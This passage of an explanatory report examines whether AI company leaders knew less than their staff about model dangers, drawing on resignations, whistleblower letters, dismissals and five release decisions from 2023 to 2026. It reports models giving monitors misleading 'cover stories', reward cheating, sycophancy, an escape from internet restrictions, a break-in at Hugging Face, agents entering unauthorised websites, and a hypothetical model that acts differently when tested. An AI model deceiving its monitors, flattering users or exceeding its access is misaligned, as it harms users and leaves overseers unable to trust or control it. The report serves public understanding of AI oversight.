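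Outsiders can't tell which of these findings Anthropic's leaders discussed. The company said it withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, which testers had demonstrated directly. The findings about the model's internals had a clearer effect among staff lower in the company, who sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had exposed.

### Confidence and shared ignorance

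Once Briakou and colleagues had counted the sentence pairs, specialists could know that Pichai was wrong about Bengali. Most of the gap over internals is a difference in confidence, since neither executives nor engineers can explain how models reason. The researchers who rebutted Andreessen Horowitz knew that nobody could. Engineers can be overconfident too, as Lemoine was. Specialists do know some things executives may not, such as what happened when someone suppressed a particular feature, but they are far from knowing why a model behaves as it does.

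Disagreement among researchers affects what a briefing can achieve. Suppose Larch's chief executive is 95 per cent sure that a stable habit kept the log on, and five interpretability researchers who have seen the same data put the chance at 20, 35, 50, 70 and 80 per cent. If only the first briefs him, he may drop to 20 per cent and become nearly as overconfident in the other direction. If he hears all five, he should end up at about 50 per cent, where an executive who admitted to having no idea might have started.

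## What AI company employees say their leaders did not know

Suppose the chief executive releases a hypothetical model, Larch, while his researchers still disagree about why it left its log on. The researcher who thinks Larch recognised the tests had written a memo saying so, and she resigns. The executive may never have seen her memo, which is the only case in which a better reporting line would help. He may have read it and thought she was wrong, in which case she needs stronger evidence. Or he may have agreed with her and released Larch anyway, because he cared less about the danger or more about the sales than she did. In that case, there was no belief gap between them.

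Insiders seldom separate the complaint that leaders didn't know about a danger from the complaint that they gave it too little weight. But most insiders who have gone public since 2024 have accused leaders of giving too little weight to dangers they knew about, and far fewer have said that leaders hadn't heard of the dangers.

### Leaders who agreed with their critics

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

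Leike's statement that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders suggests they had been warned, since he presumably told them why. He didn't say whether they doubted his view of the danger or accepted it and still put products first. Altman's public reply suggests the latter. He wrote that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. This was easy to say, but he could have disputed the criticism instead.

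Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he resigned in 2024 after more than six years and said the company wasn't ready for AGI. In his own post he added, "I don't think this is a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". He treated whether OpenAI was on track to be ready in time as a separate question, and he and the leaders may have disagreed about that.

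Other former employees have accused the companies of gambling. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his warning alongside a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that even the chief executives in the race had said the winner might well cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and accused them of gambling with people's lives, according to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026). The accusation of gambling suggests that the leaders knew they were taking a risk, though they may have badly misjudged the odds.

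### The "Right to Warn" letter and Saunders's testimony

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. By this account, the companies know about dangers that governments and the public don't.

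The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The request for an anonymous route to the board suggests that warnings sometimes don't reach it, but the letter contained no examples of this.

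One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave *The New York Times* an example that month. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety panel it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this at first, then confirmed it after the article appeared. In that case, Microsoft had not told the people responsible for approving the test.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, signed the letter but wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

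William Saunders, another signatory, had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. In *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, Tangermann quotes him explaining that he "didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". In September 2024 Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss dangerous abilities in future models. He also said that for long periods, gaps in security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

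His complaint about testing raises another possibility, that leaders don't know about a danger because the company hasn't looked for it properly. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability in 5 per cent of attempts. Testers would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing it in 10 attempts, and about a 0.6 per cent chance in 100. Either team might report "not observed". Engineers who missed the ability would be as unaware of it as the executive, but they would know how few attempts they had made.

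### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson knew what information OpenAI's leaders had because he had been responsible for much of it. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He announced his resignation in October 2026 in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In it, he doesn't seem to accuse leaders of ignoring or misreading those reports.

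Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", that the failures grow as systems become more capable, and that one could eventually be too serious to recover from.

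He pointed to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and to what happened after OpenAI tightened its controls. A model in training got around its internet restrictions, and a monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down, as it was designed to do. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026).

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a reactor or protecting the financial system. If he was right, executives and engineers both lacked this knowledge. Hiring such people might help, though Boeing had plenty of aviation experience and its managers still did not consistently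 enter safety concerns in the company's system.

Robinson, a safety staffer who quit OpenAI, mostly criticizes the company's methods. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson describing former colleagues who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" at a company that rushes from one launch to the next. Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Christiano had written of a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future, so at least one person overseeing OpenAI shared Robinson's worry.

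The decision to rely on trial and error can still depend on how likely someone thinks it is that the company could recover from a failure. Suppose an executive and a safety researcher agree on how bad a disaster would be, and both expect 12 launches, each with a 20 per cent chance of a significant failure. If the executive thinks one failure in 1,000 would be beyond repair, he or she would put the risk of disaster over the 12 launches at about 0.2 per cent. If the researcher thinks it is one in 20, his or her estimate would be about 11 per cent.

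OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The reply addresses Robinson's concern about speed better than his concern about the method.

### The Axios report

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 most directly alleges a belief gap. More than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

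The sources gave two technical reasons for alarm. The first was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. The second was that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

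Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Insiders also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use.

Several employees of frontier AI companies told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This could mean that bad test results never reached the executives, that they had read the results and weren't convinced, or that they had already accepted so many risks that another one no longer worried them. Mills doesn't say which, or whether these employees all worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Other staff feared that executives would put profits first, which is closer to Leike's complaint about priorities.

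In reply, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, which could slow releases, and Anthropic pointed to its training delays. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson thus accepted much of what the worried employees believe.

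The chief executives have expressed similar fears in public. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. Altman also called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead shared an essay by Amodei with the warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". These leaders almost certainly know that AI is dangerous, so much of the dispute must be about how soon to slow down and what to give up.

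But an executive can worry about AI in general while knowing little about a particular model. Larch's chief executive might sincerely warn a conference that AI could cause a catastrophe without knowing that last week's version of Larch gave its monitors a false explanation in 40 of 1,000 runs. An engineer who had read those 40 transcripts could fairly call him out of touch, even if he sounded more worried about AI than she did.

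### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers gave departing employees a strong reason not to criticise it. Part of their pay was equity, and they risked losing the equity they had already earned, known as vested equity, unless they signed a release within 60 days. Those who signed promised never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

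Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its papers. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His claim not to have known became harder to accept days later, when Piper published documents showing that he had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company sweeping powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

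The executive says he didn't know about the clause, but his signature suggests that he could have. It doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. The clause was about contracts, not an AI system, so this wasn't the kind of belief gap that matters most here. But the case shows how hard it is to test a claim of ignorance, even when the paperwork is public.

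The agreements also make early exits difficult to interpret. People who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 may have been content, or they may have signed one. In his farewell message that month, Ilya Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe ...", though months earlier he had sent fellow directors about seventy pages of material against Altman and Brockman. Whatever his reasons for the change, a polite farewell is weak evidence that someone trusted the leadership.

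### The dismissals of 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depends on. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

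OpenAI hasn't said what the information was or who received it, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the researchers in the coverage. A company has good reason to punish someone who leaks the design of a powerful model, which rivals or criminals could use, but much less reason to punish someone who passes on a worrying test result that poses no such danger. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, also thought the type of information was crucial to whether OpenAI's response was justified, though he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked.

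The dismissals may affect what outsiders learn, since a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs is less likely to speak, or more likely to insist on anonymity. This would happen even if OpenAI was right about the three. The dismissals are not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024. The Decoder reported then that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo after an intrusion, calling the company's security inadequate, and that the memo had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his concerns hadn't led to his departure and that it had informed the board about the intrusion before he joined.

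Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a third dispute of this sort. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The timing alone doesn't show that her objections played a part in the firing, but if they did, leaders must have heard them.

### Who speaks and who stays

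Reporters hear from unhappy employees far more often than from contented ones. At a company with 1,000 staff, for example, 50 might think the executives are out of touch. If 40 per cent of those 50 talk to a reporter, and only 1 per cent of everyone else does, about two-thirds of her roughly 30 sources will be critics. Her article could accurately report what they told her and still mislead readers about what most staff think.

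Some accounts are less critical. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit when the board removed Altman. Many of them stood to gain from a share sale pending at the time, so their loyalty wasn't purely a judgement of his leadership. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025 after about a year, wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess". He had seen more attention to practical risks, such as abuse and help with bioweapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI seeking power. He and Leike could both have been right, because they were describing different kinds of safety work.

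Some people stay because they are worried. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on the superalignment team when Leike resigned, and he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would spend his last months at the company doing what he could for safety, including work on watermarking (hidden signals that identify AI-written text). But Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that departures had badly depleted OpenAI's staff working on the dangers of AGI. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will disagree less with executives in later surveys, even if nobody has changed their mind.

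Employees' finances also complicate these accounts. According to 爱范儿, most commenters on the technology forum Hacker News questioned Robinson's motives, and another reader wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help, but a critic's wealth is a poor guide to whether they are right. A critic who still holds shares loses money if the criticism lowers their value, which is a reason to believe it. One who has sold millions of dollars' worth can afford to be honest, while a colleague with a mortgage and unvested shares may have to keep quiet.

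### What documents have confirmed

The allegation about OpenAI's exit papers is the best documented, because Vox published the papers. Microsoft has admitted that the Indian test went ahead without the safety panel's approval. OpenAI has itself reported the control failure that Robinson described, and Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error switched off one of its safeguards.

Saunders told Congress that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. No published document confirms this. His claim deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but he didn't say whether executives knew about the security gaps at the time. The reports that Leike's team was short of computing power come from insiders who spoke to journalists, and OpenAI hasn't published records of how it allocated its chips.

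The claim that executives are out of touch has the least documentary support. A dated memo describing a risk, together with an executive's written reply, could show whether the executive missed the warning, rejected it or accepted the risk. The employees who spoke to Mills may have seen such exchanges, but none has become public.

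## Whether the gap changed decisions to release a model

Release decisions are better documented than executives' private beliefs. A launch has a date, staff usually test the model shortly before it, and the company often has to explain itself if something goes wrong. For five decisions between 2023 and 2026, the records show roughly what staff reported and what the people in charge did about it.

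A belief gap changed a release decision if the executives would have decided differently had they shared their staff's beliefs about the model, with their values and authority unchanged. Suppose the chief executive of the company that makes the hypothetical model Larch came to share his staff's expectation that it would switch off its log in 30 of 1,000 runs. If he would still release Larch, the gap didn't change his decision. Nobody can test this on real executives, so any answer is a judgement.

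### Bard, March 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. A third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone badly hurt or killed. In February an employee posted a note calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

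In March, members of Jen Gennai's responsible innovation team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

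Both accounts could be true. If so, the leaders received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, but may not have received the reviewers' conclusion that Bard should not be released yet. Summaries more often leave out the evidence than the conclusion.

The missing conclusion would hardly have surprised the leaders, though. They had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December, and employees said the leaders had decided that the public might forgive flaws in products that Google called "experiments", which suggests that they expected mistakes. At a meeting that month, Gennai told her team that a product might not need to reach 99 per cent on fairness, Google's measure of bias, and that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough. The requirement for child safety stayed at 100 per cent. Google was making a value judgement about how much error to accept, and the reviewers had no power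 to impose a stricter standard. Staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had instructions not to get in the way.

Leaders and employees may also have differed, to a smaller extent, in their beliefs about users. A leader might assume that hardly anyone would learn to dive from a chatbot with a disclaimer, while an employee who had just read Bard's diving advice might be less sure. But some employees disagreed with the reviewers, and thought that Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than its competitors.

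If the leaders had shared the reviewers' beliefs, they would probably still have launched Bard, because ChatGPT would have been just as much of a threat. They might have launched it a few weeks later and with tighter limits on dangerous subjects. The Bloomberg investigation, published a month after the launch, reported no injuries from following Bard's advice. Google kept the chatbot running and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

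### One week to test GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework. In a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people said that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

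But the employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so they and the executives seem to have believed similar things about the model. The employees complained that OpenAI had treated its own safety procedure as an afterthought.

Someone can expect a model to pass and still reasonably object to a short test. Suppose everyone at the company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a month of testing has a 90 per cent chance of finding the ability, and a week has a 60 per cent chance. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.5 per cent if it passes the month-long test, but only to about 2 per cent if it passes the one-week test. Even if they agree on all these numbers, an executive may think the difference is too small to justify delaying the launch, while a tester may think it is far too large to accept.

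A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, gave the *Post* a more favourable account. He said a week had been enough for the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that there wouldn't be much time to analyse the results.

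The fallback plan is decent evidence that the leaders were willing to release a different model if a result was bad, though the plan was not designed to change the release date. It also depended on someone recognising an alarming result within days, which is harder when both testers and reviewers are short of time.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The preparedness team's representative summed up the team's feelings afterward as "Let's not do it again." If the executives had shared their staff's beliefs about GPT-4o, they would almost certainly have released it anyway, since the staff thought it would pass. If they had shared the staff's values, they might have allowed a few more weeks of testing.

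### The update that felt "slightly off", April 2025

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision. Besides flattering people, the update endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could be dangerous for people who were in poor mental health or relied on ChatGPT emotionally.

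The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

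A toy example shows how that can happen. A user asks about leaving her job to sell novelty ice cubes. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 7.2 overall and the flattering one 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer scores 6 and the flattering one 7, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave the two signals.

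OpenAI then ran automated tests of the finished update's performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

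The automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test before launch measured it. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

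OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the harm by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day.

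#### Why good ratings outweighed the testers

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was particularly unsuitable for this update because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. A version that had learned to win users' approval would also win it in the test. Quadrupling the number of users would have halved the margin of error, but the test would still have measured how much people enjoyed the flattery.

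How much weight the ratings deserved depends on what the decision-maker thought they measured. Suppose he first gives an update a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw in its manner. The testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a flawed update as about a sound one, so their unease raises the chance to 25 per cent. He then hears that users liked the update. If he thinks users are half as likely to like a flawed update as a sound one, the chance drops to about 14 per cent, and he may well release it. But if the most likely flaw is flattery, users might be 1.2 times as likely to like a flawed update, and the same ratings should raise the chance from 25 to about 29 per cent.

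This was a difference in belief, but not clearly one between executives and engineers. OpenAI didn't say who made the decision or how senior they were. Engineers presumably built the automated tests and ran the A/B test, so the disagreement may have been partly between two groups of technical staff. Any executives involved could have received accurate reports of every finding and still trusted the wrong one.

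The error was easier to make because an expert's bad impression of the model's personality could not stop a launch, as a failed safety test could. OpenAI used even its tests for deception and for hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, more to track progress than to block a release. Differences in values probably mattered less, since this was a routine update, OpenAI's account mentions no rival's launch, and waiting a week would have done little harm.

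Decision-makers might have released the model even if they had agreed with the testers, because the testers' beliefs were vague. Someone who agreed that the model felt slightly off might have released it and planned to adjust the tone later. It would have been more useful to ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them and look for what those had in common. That might have exposed the sycophancy within a few days, since hundreds of millions of users exposed it in about three days.

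#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them well and the A/B test looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before general release and report to the company. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so it also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

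These changes address both causes. Better tests and a wider range of evidence should make decision-makers' beliefs more accurate, and the new blocking rule gives testers' impressions some formal weight. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to stop a launch. Someone still has to decide whether "slightly off" is enough to stop one, probably when user ratings are strong.

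### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's executives seem to have believed their testers about Mythos Preview almost immediately. Early signs of the model's ability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before giving it to staff widely. It made an early version available internally on 24 February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried the model and was staggered by what it could do.

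Tangermann, in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*, quotes Logan Graham, head of the 15-person team that looks for dangerous abilities: "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The executives were apparently alarmed too. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

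The Mythos testers could show an executive a working attack on a widely used operating system. That is much harder to discount than a feeling that a model's tone has changed, which is what OpenAI's expert testers had the year before. Outsiders could also check Mythos's ability to carry out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a step up from earlier ones.

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. Its executives could therefore have released the model generally without breaking the policy, so the decision probably depended on what they believed about the model's hacking ability and how much they cared. Agreement between executives and staff seems to have mattered more here than in the other four decisions. The April staff survey about Mythos Preview covered a different ability, replacing a junior researcher,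 and doesn't show how staff felt about the restriction.

Outsiders disagreed about whether restricting the model was wise. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers wanted every defender to have it, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. They could accept the testers' account of its power and still prefer a wide release, if they thought it would help defenders more than attackers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by how much depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

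The restriction was also looser than it sounds. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post, argued that the launch partners got access weeks before the company published its risk analysis. Because those partners run so much of the internet's software, the post argued, their access already counted as a public deployment, and Anthropic's policy required a risk analysis for that.

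By 28 May, Anthropic was planning a wide release of models with similar hacking ability and credited "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It launched one of them, Fable 5, on 9 June. Quartz (2026) reported that before the launch, the American government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked universally. Fortune (2026) described criticism of Anthropic for quietly downgrading certain requests, which led the company to change course, and within days of the launch both Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, had been shut down under a US export-control directive.

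Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the June release as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The world hadn't ended, he wrote, and a model that was too dangerous in April was on sale two months later with some guardrails added. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped in the meantime. The quick reversal suggests that the company never thought the model itself had to stay withheld. But it is little evidence of what would have happened in April without the restriction, because the public never had the model without guardrails.

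### GPT-6 Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's decision to slow Astra followed its written rules more directly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI explained that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt anything dangerous.

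Some of the slowing had started earlier, for a different reason. After another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its systems. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

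Neither Axios nor OpenAI described any argument between staff and executives over Astra, and Dalton and the company gave much the same account in the same week. Everyone may have agreed, or some engineers may have wanted a longer pause, or no pause, and not said so publicly.

OpenAI's rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. In August, the company had to act because nobody could show that Astra was below the threshold. The night before *Challenger* flew, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. Under a rule like OpenAI's, an executive who thinks a model is probably safe and an engineer who thinks it probably isn't should both agree to slow down, as long as neither is sure. A belief gap is then less likely to affect the decision, though someone still has to judge what counts as ruling out a danger.

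Further testing supported the caution. On 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take control of the computer running it. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

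Whether the safeguards were good enough is partly a question of values. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5 per cent. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and other systems monitor repeated misuse, so the true risk should be lower. Stricter refusals also block people who are trying to repair software, and OpenAI expected some of its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work.

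OpenAI also had to judge how Astra would behave when nobody was trying to misuse it. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra did so in none. The concern that Larch behaves well only when it recognises a test could also apply to Astra.

In October, OpenAI delayed Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported her explanation and said that AI agents had recently exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering US government websites without permission. The apparent agreement over Astra may not extend to later models, since by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted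 that the companies could safely release their newest ones.

### The five decisions compared

| Decision | What staff reported | What the company did | Difference that mattered most | If executives had shared staff's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | False and dangerous answers; reviewers thought it wasn't ready | Launched it as an "experiment" | Values, then authority | Probably a later or narrower launch |
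| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for testing, though they expected a pass | Launched on schedule | Values, and authority over the date | Almost certainly the same launch |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers found it "slightly off" | Released it, then withdrew it within days | Belief about what user ratings showed | Possibly a delay, if someone had investigated |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could attack major operating systems and browsers unaided | Offered it only to selected partners | No visible gap | They apparently did |
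| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests couldn't rule out the Critical level | Slowed work, added safeguards and released it in September | No visible gap; a written rule applied | They apparently did |

Only the April 2025 decision seems to have resulted mainly from a difference in belief, but both sides may have been engineers. Better briefings would have done little to change the decisions to release Bard and the original GPT-4o, because the leaders already knew most of their staff's concerns.

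The dangers in 2023 and 2026 were different, so the later decisions don't show that executives had learned to listen. A working attack on a browser is easier to demonstrate than the harm from a bad answer about diving, and governments were paying close attention to hacking by 2026. Both restrictions also left the companies with something to sell fairly soon. A warning would be a harder test if executives couldn't verify it quickly and the company needed to release the model that month.

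### Warnings that came to nothing

A defender of the executives could object that the first three cases, like *Challenger*, are famous because something went wrong or somebody complained to a reporter, so staff warnings look more accurate in the public record than they are.

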